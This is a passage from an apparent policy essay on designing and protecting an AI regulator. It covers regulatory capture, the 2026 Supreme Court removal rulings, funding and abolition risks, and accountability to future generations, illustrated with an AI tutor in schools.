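Two researchers read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and agreed on none for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Some of what they count as capture, such as a company's claim that a rule would stifle innovation, is also ordinary political argument and may be correct.

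A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited significantly fewer research and legal sources than universities, governments and civil society groups did. This complicates the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material.

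This suggests that public comments alone do not give companies control of the evidence. But the study counted citations, so it could not detect test results a company kept secret or what its executives told officials in private. Earlier research cited by Tran and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. A company may not need more citations to influence rules if officials already depend on its cooperation.

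### Which defenses work?

Lawmakers often try to protect an agency by making it independent of the president. The legal scholar Rachel Barkow argued in 2010 that this does little against capture by industry, because companies can still lobby the agency directly or work through Congress. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission is formally independent, yet its staff fell from almost 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007. Barkow recommends paying more attention to an agency's funding, the jobs its staff take after leaving, and its relations with other agencies.

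Funding that no single firm controls can help a public body resist capture. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the funding alone achieved.

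An AI regulator could charge every frontier developer a compulsory levy and assign their auditors itself. If the levy were based on company size, the regulator would still depend heavily on a few large developers for funding, so no company should be able to reduce its payment by objecting to a decision.

**Cooling-off periods.** US law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave. They can still take a job with a company the agency regulates and advise colleagues there on how to lobby. A longer ban might remove more temptation, but it would deter engineers from joining the agency. The conflicting studies of patent examiners and securities lawyers suggest that a ban will help more in some jobs than in others. Paying departing officials during the ban would make it fairer and probably easier to enforce.

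**In-house experts.** Moss and Carpenter report a comparison by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who found that three US public health agencies had more scientific expertise of their own than the bureau that oversees gun dealers, and were more independent of the industries they regulated. Expertise may not explain that independence, since the health agencies also had broader political support. McCarty recommends separate training and career paths for regulators so that they don't have to look to the industry for promotion. For AI, this would require salaries well above the normal government scale.

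Mehta would also let company engineers serve temporarily in groups that respond to dangerous findings, under rules that exclude them from some cases. This would bring in current knowledge at lower cost, but an engineer who stepped aside whenever her own company was involved might still share its view of other companies.

A regulator's experts are of little use if they cannot examine the model. A legal right to test models and demand records would prevent a developer from withdrawing cooperation after a critical report. But a company can still respond slowly or bury the important files among thousands of others, so the regulator also needs deadlines and enough staff to know what to ask for.

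**A public advocate.** Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1992 that a public interest group should see all the regulator's information, take part in its negotiations with companies and have the same power to sue. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Many US states already pay an official to represent consumers when electricity companies ask to raise prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that state regulators allowed companies lower returns where such advocates existed. In the example, an advocate for pupils could challenge the developer's study before the Authority relied on it. Companies could try to capture the advocate too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its role.

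The European Commission discloses its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, which let campaigners calculate that 77 percent of the 2023 meetings on AI were with industry. Disclosure reveals an imbalance but doesn't correct it, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. Public notice and comment goes further by letting opponents respond before a rule takes effect.

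**Rival bodies.** If two agencies oversee the same company, it has to influence both. State and federal supervisors take turns inspecting some American banks. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2014 that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, so a second body can reveal leniency in the first. The banks could not choose which supervisor came next. If companies can choose their overseer, as bond issuers choose rating agencies, competition may encourage leniency instead. Moss and Carpenter infer from McCarty's model that dividing oversight between agencies may also reduce their expertise and make them more dependent on the industry. For AI, a small second body with a right to see the main regulator's evidence may be more practical than two full regulators.

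Courts provide another check, but only after a decision and only if someone with the right to sue does so. All these defenses take money or time. An AI regulator should probably start with legal access, independent funding and its own experts, because advocates and courts can do little until someone has collected the evidence.

### When others use the regulator

Groups other than companies might also want to control an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the incomes of many established groups, including educators, doctors and lawyers. A teachers' union might ask the Authority to keep the model out of schools to protect jobs, but cite only the harm to children's reasoning. That harm might still be real, so the Authority would have to judge the evidence separately from the union's motives.

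A government can also turn safety powers against companies it dislikes. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department said it could not let a supplier restrict lawful military uses. In March a federal judge in California blocked the designation, finding that it was probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

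An AI regulator with the power to withdraw models would give a hostile government another way to pressure companies. The government might not need to use that power, since a company that feared a long investigation could change its products or stop criticizing ministers. Customers could lose a useful model, and the public would have less reason to believe later safety warnings.

Formal independence matters much more against capture by ministers than against capture by industry. A regulator that takes no orders from ministers can refuse to punish their enemies. The law could also require it to apply the same published thresholds to every developer, give its evidence when it restricts a model, and defend urgent orders in court within days. A company's claim of persecution should also face a strict test, because any company that loses a case has reason to say it was persecuted. The best evidence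 of persecution would be that a favored competitor did the same thing and went unpunished.

### Why a regulator may be too cautious

A regulator can also fail the public without anyone capturing it. Suppose the model would bring benefits of 10 if it is safe and cause a loss of 40 if it is harmful. Let *p* be the probability that it is harmful. Society gains on average from releasing it if:

10(1 − *p*) > 40*p*

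Releasing the model benefits society on average if *p*, the chance that it is harmful, is below 20 percent. But suppose officials get all the blame for an accident and only a tenth of the blame for benefits lost through delay. They then treat the benefits as worth 1 instead of 10, and will release the model only if *p* is below about 2.4 percent. They would block a model with a 10 percent chance of being harmful, even though releasing it would bring society an average gain of 5.

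Blame can also make the same officials too lenient. If the harm would take twenty years to appear, they might expect only a twentieth of the blame and treat a loss of 40 as a loss of 2. They would then release the model if *p* was below 33 percent, although society should refuse it above 20 percent. An AI regulator that fears blame may therefore be too strict about sudden accidents and too lenient about slow harm to pupils' reasoning.

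In medicines regulation, the bias seems to vary by disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat estimated in 2019 that the usual US standard of evidence was much too strict for drugs against some deadly diseases, such as pancreatic cancer, and somewhat too lenient for drugs against some less deadly ones. Pressure from patients can also give officials a reason to avoid delay. In 2002 Daniel Carpenter found that the US Food and Drug Administration approved drugs faster when the disease received more news coverage and its patients were better organized.

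That pressure helps people who know what they are waiting for, but a pupil who would have learned more with an AI tutor may never find out. The estimates suggested earlier of how many people are waiting for delayed products would partly correct for this. An outside body should also check a random sample of the regulator's decisions some years later, including approvals of models that caused no trouble. Officials would then have to answer for mistakes that went unnoticed as well as accidents.

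## Who can dismiss, defund or abolish such a body?

A government that wants an AI model in schools before an election can dismiss the officials who object, cut their agency's funding or abolish the agency. A safeguard against one of these threats often does nothing to prevent the others.

The usual defense against dismissal is *for-cause removal protection*, a rule that lets a president or minister dismiss an official only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. Many American regulators relied on it for most of a century. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court removed this protection from one of those regulators, and its reasoning covers almost any federal agency that regulates companies.

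### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces about 80 laws, mostly on competition and consumer protection. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and the law let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered the government to reinstate her.

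That court was following *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision about the same agency and the same clause. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed a commissioner, William Humphrey, who disagreed with him about the agency's work. The justices held that Congress could protect commissioners from dismissal because the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court, and had no executive power.

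In 2026 six justices overruled that decision and three dissented. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president, who needs officers to help him carry out the laws. If the president could not dismiss these officers, Roberts argued, they would be using his power without answering to him. Roberts also relied on the First Congress, which in 1789 debated who could remove department heads and concluded that the president could. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and Roberts counted all three as executive power.

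Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the Constitution leaves the question to Congress and the president. Congress has protected the heads of some commissions since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents have accepted this. She also argued that other safeguards depend on removal protection. A law can reserve seats for the opposition party, for example, but a president who can dismiss anyone can empty those seats. The FTC had only two commissioners left by the time of the ruling.

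Sotomayor named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies likely to come under the president's control. If she is right, Christopher Hanson, whom Trump dismissed from the commission without cause in 2025, would probably have no claim to his old job.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Supreme Court also decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a case about the US central bank. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve whose term runs until 2038, after a housing official accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The justices voted 5–4 to leave in place an order that keeps her in office while she challenges the dismissal.

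The majority held that Trump should have explained the evidence to Cook and given her a way to respond by a set deadline. A social media post telling her to resign was not enough. The majority also held that judges can review a president's reasons for dismissing a governor, and that those reasons must be substantial.

The justices also upheld the Federal Reserve's protection itself, on historical grounds. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816, and the president controlled neither. Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as their successor. This history overlaps with the economists' argument about time inconsistency. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless, and Roberts says it then realized it would have to "tie its own hands". But his legal argument depends on what the founders did, so it doesn't help an agency that has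 an equally good economic case but no such history.

Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). As of 6 July, when that analysis was published, Cook was still in office and the lower courts had yet to establish the facts. Trump may try again to remove Cook if he follows the required procedure. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official quoted in Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*, said it was not yet clear how a second attempt would fare.

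### An American AI regulator after the rulings

The AI regulator in the example would write testing rules, fine developers and order models off the market. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect members of a commission with such powers from being dismissed without cause. If so, a president who had promised the model to schools could dismiss the commissioners the day before they voted to delay it, without giving a reason.

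If Congress wrote removal protection into the law anyway, it could make matters worse. In earlier cases the Supreme Court struck out the removal clause and left the rest of the law in force. Congress might then have created a powerful regulator that the president could direct, including against companies he disliked. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power if it had expected the president to control them. Congress would also struggle to take the power back, because the president could veto the bill. As a precaution, Congress could add a clause that ends the regulator's power to withdraw models if a court strikes down the protection.

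Congress could still require a *quorum* (a minimum number of members who must be present before a commission can act) or a vote large enough to need support from the minority party. If an AI commission had five members and a quorum of four, a president who dismissed two would leave it unable to act until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The National Labor Relations Board spent most of 2025 without a quorum after Trump dismissed one of its members.

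Such a stalemate protects people only if developers need the commission's approval before they release a model, because the model then stays out of schools. If developers can instead release models unless the commission objects, they can release any model during the stalemate.

The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general rules on agency procedure. The duties and deadlines in the illustrative clause could therefore bind whoever the president appointed. An American mandate now has to rely more on precise duties and less on the independence of the people carrying them out.

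Presidents may also be able to dismiss the regulator's engineers. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the ruling gives presidents an argument for dismissing lower-ranking officers and civil servants, although it did not decide whether Congress can protect them.

### Five ways round the ruling

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under government supervision. The directors of FINRA, the SRO for American stockbrokers, are not government officers, so the president cannot dismiss them.

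The obstacle is the *private nondelegation doctrine*, under which Congress cannot let private parties regulate others unless a government agency has the final say. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. In 2022 an appeals court rejected a private authority for horse racing because the FTC had too little control over its rules. Congress then let the FTC change those rules, but courts later disagreed about whether the authority could enforce them. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before FINRA's government supervisor had reviewed the decision.

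A private AI board could employ experts and draft standards, but it probably could not ban a model on its own authority. Its government supervisor would have to be able to overrule it, and the president could dismiss that supervisor. The government could not solve this by choosing the directors itself, either. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was part of the government for constitutional purposes, partly because the government appointed most of its board. A private board would still make interference slower and more visible.

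An advisory body that tested models and published the results might keep its removal protection, because Roberts noted that powers to investigate and inform may merely assist Congress, in which case they are not executive. But Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, whose main job is to investigate accidents and recommend changes, among the agencies at risk. Even if the protection held, an advisory body could only warn about the pupils, much as Finland's committee could.

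**A body attached to Congress.** Only Congress can remove the head of its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, who serves a 15-year term. The Supreme Court accepts that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) says the new rule may not apply to legislative agencies. But the Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. Congress could therefore give an AI office attached to it a right to developers' records and usage logs, but not the power to delay a release.

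Presidents may contest even this arrangement. Trump tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Supreme Court, without ruling on the merits, let her stay while her case continues.

The ruling doesn't stop a state from protecting its own officials from dismissal, because it interprets the part of the Constitution that concerns the president. California's utility commissioners serve six-year terms, and the legislature can remove them only for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption, by a two-thirds vote in each house. The state could protect an AI regulator in the same way and give it the power to block models. New York has not done so, and its new AI office belongs to a department whose head the governor can dismiss at will.

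This route combines independence and real power better than the other four. But Congress can override state laws on AI, and the Justice Department is already challenging some of them in court.

Seeking an exception like the Federal Reserve's is probably the least promising way to protect an AI regulator from removal by the president. Congress might try to put AI regulation inside the Federal Reserve, but the Supreme Court declined in a footnote to endorse new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. An AI regulator could instead claim its own exception, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the justices may look for a founding-era model, and no eighteenth-century body tested new technologies for slow harm to the public. Justice Sotomayor cited several early commissions as evidence that Congress could create independent agencies, but the majority replied that the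 president could remove their members too.

### Protection in Europe and Britain

| Body | Who can dismiss its leaders | Who controls its money | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US federal AI regulator | The president, for any reason | Congress, usually every year | Congress, by law |
| European Central Bank | The EU's Court of Justice, at the bank's own request, for serious misconduct or unfitness | The bank | All EU member states, by changing the treaties |
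| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission, within the EU budget | The Commission can reorganize it, but only new legislation can remove the powers in the AI Act |
| A UK regulator created by statute | Usually ministers, on grounds set out in its Act | Ministers, or the regulator itself if it collects a levy | Parliament, by an ordinary Act |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | Ministers | Ministers |

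The European Central Bank has the strongest protection. The EU's treaties forbid governments from instructing it and also protect the heads of national central banks. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption authorities suspended the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs. The Court of Justice annulled the suspension a year later because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct.

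However, a treaty is extremely hard to correct. If governments put an AI body's mandate in a treaty, they should probably include only its purpose and independence, and leave thresholds and indicators to ordinary law.

The AI Office has much less protection because it is a department of the Commission, staffed by Commission officials. No single national government can dismiss them, but the Commission can direct their work, and it also pursues the EU's adoption target for businesses. A separate agency would face legal limits. Since the 1958 *Meroni* case, EU judges have restricted how much discretion the EU's institutions can hand to outside bodies. They relaxed the restriction in 2014, but an agency free to weigh the interests of pupils against those of patients might still exceed it.

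No British Parliament can bind a later one, so Parliament could repeal even the 1998 Act that gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Ministers can also push out the head of a public body without formally dismissing them. In January 2025 the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down under pressure from a government that wanted regulators to do more for growth. His interim replacement had previously run Amazon's British business. Establishing the AI Security Institute in statute would still help protect it, because ministers would have to win a vote in Parliament before closing it.

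### Securing the money

A body whose leaders are protected from dismissal still needs money to test AI models. In most countries the legislature approves spending every year, so opponents can try to cut it each time. Suppose a regulator wants to follow a group of pupils for ten years, and each vote carries a 10 percent risk that the study loses its funding. The study has about a 35 percent chance of finishing with ten yearly votes, and an 81 percent chance with two five-year settlements, provided that nobody reopens them.

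Governments sometimes reopen multi-year budgets. The US Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance to shield it from political pressure. In July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation shut down. The EU's seven-year budgets are more secure, because changing the overall plan requires agreement among the member states.

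An industry levy funds a regulator from outside the government's budget, though it can make the regulator dependent on the companies that pay. It also does little to protect the regulator's funding unless the regulator may spend the money without further permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects most of its budget in fees, but Congress still decides each year how much it can spend. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority sets and spends its own fees.

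The US Constitution allows Congress to give an agency a permanent source of funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded from the Federal Reserve's earnings, up to a legal cap. Lenders argued that the Constitution required Congress to approve the amount regularly, but the Supreme Court rejected this by seven votes to two in May 2024. It held that an appropriation need only be a law that authorizes spending from a stated source for stated purposes. Congress could therefore fund an AI regulator permanently from a levy on frontier developers.

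That victory did not secure the bureau's funding. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, requested no money from the Federal Reserve for the next quarter. That July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. A law on permanent funding should therefore set a minimum amount and have it paid automatically, so that a director chosen by the president cannot decline it, although Congress could still change the law.

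### Abolition

Opponents can sometimes close a body without repealing a law. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, which advised ministers on long-term policy, had no statute of its own and closed in 2011 after the government withdrew its funding. The US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but left the law that created it in place. Israel's post of commissioner for future generations likewise remained in law for years after its work stopped.

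An expiry date makes a body even easier to abolish. Congress let the first national bank's charter lapse in 1811. President Andrew Jackson could not dismiss most of the second bank's directors, who answered only to private shareholders, but in 1832 he vetoed an extension of its charter.

Expiry dates are useful after the 2026 rulings. If an agency's power to withdraw models expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, a president who abused that power could not keep it by vetoing a repeal. Congress could set an expiry date for that power alone and leave the agency's duties to test models and publish the results permanent.

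No ordinary law can stop a later legislature from abolishing a body. Legislators could remove even the Federal Reserve's protection, and Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed*, quotes Kavanaugh's view that any end to it must come "through the legislative process". Wide initial support doesn't prevent later calls for repeal. British MPs passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously in 2008, creating an independent committee to advise on emissions targets. In October 2025 the Conservatives, by then the main opposition party, promised to repeal the Act.

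A constitution or treaty offers more protection, though a constitution did not preserve the independence of Hungary's ombudsman. Another reason to have a separate agency run the yearly school tests is that it would keep publishing the results if the regulator were abolished.

### Is the power to dismiss a kind of accountability?

Roberts argues that voters are better off when the president can dismiss regulators, because they know whom to blame "and whom to fire" if a single elected person is responsible. He also doubts that independent agencies are free of politics, since officials who escape the president's control often become more dependent on Congress. His argument is somewhat persuasive for AI, because a delay benefits some people and harms others, and Tucker too would leave major choices of that kind to elected politicians.

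Sotomayor answers that voters' elected representatives have chosen to create independent agencies for more than a century. In her view, a president who can dismiss anyone can use agencies to reward allies and punish enemies. He may not even need to dismiss commissioners, because those who want to keep their jobs will consider what he wants before they vote. *A President Unbound*, in the California Law Review, cites a 1988 opinion in which Chief Justice William Rehnquist, a conservative, referred to the "coercive influence" of the removal power.

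Roberts's argument also works much better for sudden harms than for slow ones. Voters can punish a president for a cyberattack that a regulator failed to prevent last month. But a president can serve for ten years at most, and children who start school this year will not turn twenty-five for almost twenty years. By the time anyone knows how well they reason, the president who overruled the regulator will have left office, so voters will not be able to hold that president accountable at an election.

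## To whom should such a body answer?

The pupils in the example will be able to vote in ten years or so, and some may then object to what the regulator did, but a person born in 2060 has no way to influence a decision made today. *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations* points out that "ombudsman" is an odd title for someone who speaks for the unborn, because an ombudsman investigates complaints and the unborn cannot make any. In the same work, Anderson finds a closer parallel in the executor of a will, who also acts for people unable to speak for themselves. But an executor has written instructions and deals with one person's affairs, whereas an AI regulator would have no instructions from future people and would make decisions affecting millions of them.

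### Who could stand in for future people?

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, distinguishes accountability to a forum from transparency and participation, which people often confuse with it. A regulator that posts its test results online is being transparent, but nobody has to read the results or ask about them. Consulting teachers before a decision lets them participate, but they have no conduct to judge yet.

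The consequences for an official can be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, lost her reputation through publicity alone. For Bovens, it is enough that an official could face consequences, even if none follow.

The forum also need not be the person who was harmed or whoever gave the official power. A court is neither, yet it can hold a minister to account. Existing institutions can therefore examine how a regulator treated people who are not yet born, but giving them a reason to do so is harder. Members of parliament can judge trade-offs on behalf of the public, but a delay hurts their own voters. Judges are more independent, but they wait for someone to sue. Auditors investigate without waiting for a complaint, but usually cannot enforce their findings.

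The regulator should probably answer mainly to the legislature, which wrote its mandate and can change it. The other forums it answers to can raise questions that legislators have little reason to raise.

### The democratic objection

Suppose the regulator keeps the AI tutor out of schools for three years. Parents want it, the government they elected promised it, and a child who is failing mathematics needs it now. Unelected officials tell them to wait, partly for the sake of people who do not yet exist. The parents cannot vote these officials out, and nobody can prove the officials wrong about what future people want, because future people cannot say they would have preferred the tutor.

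An official could defend almost any policy by claiming that it benefits people not yet born. González-Ricoy quotes the philosopher Anja Karnein's warning that speaking for future generations may become "a convenient and self-righteous way to avoid their duties to contemporaries". Officials could also misuse money more easily if nobody expected results for decades.

Sacrifices for the future can fall on people who have little to spare. Caney, in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, gives the example of French president Emmanuel Macron, who cut taxes for the wealthy while introducing a carbon tax that raised living costs for poor households. His former environment minister, Nicolas Hulot, said that politicians must think about the "end of the month" as well as the "end of the world".

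The political philosopher Dennis Thompson considers it a virtue of democracy that it resists zealots and revolutionaries who demand great sacrifices for a distant goal. In *Representing Future Generations* (2010), he also argues that citizens should have a voice in making laws even if their views about justice are mistaken. So even a regulator that knew exactly what people today owe to those living in 2076 would need some further authority to make them meet that obligation.

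One reply is that the existing system also makes decisions for people without their consent. A government that puts the model in every school imposes the risk on later generations, and González-Ricoy argues that this needs justifying as much as a new institution does. He also compares future people to an unconscious patient, whom a doctor may treat without consent if it is in the patient's interest. But the patient usually bears the risks of the treatment and can question the doctor after waking up. The regulator would impose burdens on living people to protect others, who could never question it. The comparison supports considering future people's interests, but not giving officials the final say over who bears the burdens.

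### Three answers to the objection

Thompson would narrow what officials protect. He proposes that present citizens act as trustees of the democratic process, so that later citizens have at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as people have now. A more demanding version would give later citizens as much of this capacity as possible without reducing that of present citizens. Either way, trustees only have to leave people in 2076 able to choose, for example, national parks or AI tutors, without guessing which they will want.

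Thompson's idea works well for the pension office that replaced its clerks with a model. If nobody can run the office without the model, later voters cannot choose to stop using it. But it covers only part of welfare. An AI product could make people lonelier or less healthy without weakening their control over their government, and the trustees would then have no reason to act.

Thompson would let the trustees temporarily stop a government action that seriously threatened later democratic choice, and independent judges would review each challenge. The trustees would be hard to hold to account, which he accepts "cannot be avoided". He hopes the role will shape how they behave. It might, but the parents in the example would want more assurance than that.

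The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose giving the future a stronger place in government. Harris's *Summary* of their chapter, *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, lists research institutes inside government, a citizens' assembly on the future, statements of how policies will affect future generations, and an upper house of the legislature to represent those generations. The research institutes and impact statements would give politicians better information without taking decisions away from them. An upper house that could block laws would face a stronger form of the democratic objection, because its members would have power over every area of policy but could not answer to the future people they represented.

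Caney wants to make politicians pay attention to the future while leaving the decisions to them. An independent council would identify long-term trends, and every party would publish a "Manifesto for the Future" in response. Parliament would set aside days to debate the manifestos, and a select committee would examine the long-term effects of all government policies and propose amendments. Councils of ordinary citizens would also suggest topics. This package largely avoids the democratic objection, but a government could take part in every debate and still release the school model. Caney doubts that any reform can fully overcome the weak position of future people.

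These proposals suggest different rules for different harms. The regulator's power to block a model is easiest to defend where the harm would take choices away from later citizens. For other harms, the regulator could act first, but elected politicians could openly overrule it. That would also fit Tucker's tests for delegation.

### How the regulator could answer

A regulator has to publish its reasons before anyone else can judge them. A useful explanation would give the evidence, the options the regulator rejected, its estimate of the harm from delay, and the findings that would change its decision. If the Authority said only that the model "may harm learning", neither the developer nor a worried parent could tell whether it had done its job.

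A legislative committee can hold hearings to question the body's chair in public, call AI developers and independent researchers as witnesses, and then publish its own conclusions. Most legislators know little about training AI models, so the committee needs technical advisers who do not work for the body or the industry. Hearings tend to follow the news, so the committee should also hold one every year on slow harms, such as those to school pupils, even when there has been no scandal.

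**Judicial review.** A judge usually asks whether the regulator followed the law and considered the evidence, without reconsidering its choice of policy. Review protects developers from arbitrary treatment, but it can bias the regulator toward approval because a company that loses sales has good reason to sue, while pupils rarely sue. The law could also let the pupils' advocate described earlier sue. Anderson suggests a milder role for courts, modeled on Britain's Human Rights Act, in which judges interpret laws in favor of future generations where possible. If they find a conflict, they tell Parliament but leave the law in force.

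An auditor can check whether the regulator ran the studies it paid for, met its deadlines and reported its figures honestly. The auditor's mandate should cover results as well as procedures, to avoid the limits on the Welsh auditor.

**An internal evaluation office.** Staff inside the regulator can see drafts and disagreements that outsiders miss, but they need protection from the managers they criticize. The International Monetary Fund's evaluation office reports to the Fund's executive board and is independent of management. In 2011 it found that the Fund had failed to warn clearly of the financial crisis, partly because of groupthink. This finding came more than two years after the crash, so an AI regulator's evaluators should also record their objections before major decisions.

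**Citizens' assemblies.** A government picks ordinary people more or less at random, gives them time and expert help, and asks for a recommendation. British Columbia used an assembly in 2004 to review its voting system, and Thompson reports that nearly all the members became remarkably competent in a technical subject. About 58 percent of voters then supported the assembly's proposal in a referendum, just short of the 60 percent required. An assembly could advise on how much learning a society should give up for cheaper tutoring. But its members answer to nobody, so Parliament should make the final decision.

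Scheduled reviews let politicians change the mandate without waiting for a crisis. Canada's government and central bank reconsider their inflation target every five years, after publishing research on the alternatives. Politicians could use similar reviews to revise an AI regulator's indicators and discount rate. Unlike an expiry date, a review would leave the existing mandate in force if they failed to agree.

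### The duty to respond

Politicians can ignore good advice if nobody requires them to respond to it. Rose counts requiring them to justify any refusal in writing as one of the "hard" powers mentioned earlier.

Britain's Climate Change Committee has relied on such a duty since 2008. The Climate Change Act limits the country's emissions through five-year *carbon budgets*. The Committee recommends a level for each budget about twelve years before it begins. Ministers then propose a level for Parliament to approve, and they must publish their reasons if they depart from the Committee's advice. The Committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, normally by 30 June, and the government must respond to its points by 15 October. As with the Bank of England's open letter, the government must respond without anyone having to request it.

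Governments led by both main parties set the first six budgets at or close to the recommended levels. Britain met the first three, and its emissions are now about half their 1990 level. A recession, the pandemic and the decline of coal power also reduced emissions, so not all of the fall is due to the Committee.

Its advice has had less effect on immediate decisions. In July 2024 the Committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. It has also advised against expanding airports without a national plan to manage their capacity, yet in January 2025 the government backed a third runway at Heathrow. Ministers face little opposition when they accept a distant target, but refusing a runway upsets people now. Similarly, a government might adopt a goal for pupils' reasoning in 2038 and still approve this year's AI model against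 the body's advice.

Courts have made the duty to explain somewhat stronger. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's climate strategy was unlawful. Officials had estimated the effects of some policies, which together would deliver about 95 percent of the cuts needed for the sixth budget, but the published strategy did not explain how the government would achieve the rest. The government had to write a new plan, and in 2024 the court found that one unlawful too. Judges could require an adequate explanation because the Act contained numerical targets.

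The Committee also depends on the ministers it advises. They appoint its members, and they left it without a permanent chair for about two years after June 2023. Repealing the Act, as the Conservatives have promised, would remove the duty.

An AI law could copy the fixed dates and add a default. If the regulator recommended keeping the model out of primary schools and the minister did not reply within 60 days, the restriction would take effect. The minister could no longer reject the advice simply by delaying.

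### The public override

New Zealand's 1989 central bank law let the bank decide monetary policy itself, with stable prices as its main goal. The government could order the bank to pursue another economic goal for up to twelve months. Ministers had to publish the order and put it before Parliament, so they could not privately tell the governor to lower interest rates before an election.

No government used this power while the law was in force. Publicity may have discouraged ministers, but they also had a milder way to influence policy openly. The finance minister and the governor set the inflation target in a public agreement, which a later government could renegotiate. A new coalition widened the target from 0–2 percent to 0–3 percent in 1996, and another government changed it to 1–3 percent in 2002.

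Making overrides public would deter ministers less in AI than in monetary policy. In the earlier model, only surprise inflation raises output, and an announced override gives workers and firms time to adjust, so the government gains much less from it. An AI developer makes just as much money from a waiver that everyone knows about, so publicity would deter ministers mainly through political embarrassment.

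New Zealand's law also let ministers change the central bank's goal without taking over its forecasts. A minister responsible for AI should likewise be able to overrule a restriction without changing the finding that led to it. Australia's central bank law usefully required that, if the government overruled the bank, Parliament receive the bank's own statement of its case as well as the government's.

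These rules work only if ministers have no less public way to get the same result. An American president who can dismiss the regulators, for example, has little reason to overrule them in public.

### Following one decision

This timetable is illustrative. In January, a study of 200 schools finds that pupils who used the model for a year solved 12 percent fewer unfamiliar problems on their own than similar pupils who had not. The Authority sends the study to the developer and the pupils' advocate, who have three weeks to comment. The developer replies that weaker pupils gained from the tutoring and that a year is too short to show a lasting loss.

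On 1 March the Authority's chair bars new sales to schools for a year. The Authority publishes the study, the developer's objections and its own replies to them. The developer sues, and within ten days a judge rules that the Authority acted lawfully. A parliamentary committee then questions the chair, the developer and two researchers who disagree about the study.

The education secretary accepts the finding but thinks pupils who have fallen behind need help now. On 1 May she signs an order lifting the restriction for twelve months, and gives that reason. The order goes to Parliament with the Authority's statement, and lapses unless Parliament approves it within 30 days. Parliament approves it, so the model goes into schools.

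The Authority has lost, but its finding stays on the record and it continues to test pupils. New results arrive the following March. If the gap has grown from 12 to 18 percent, the secretary has to decide whether to renew the order, knowing that the figure is public.

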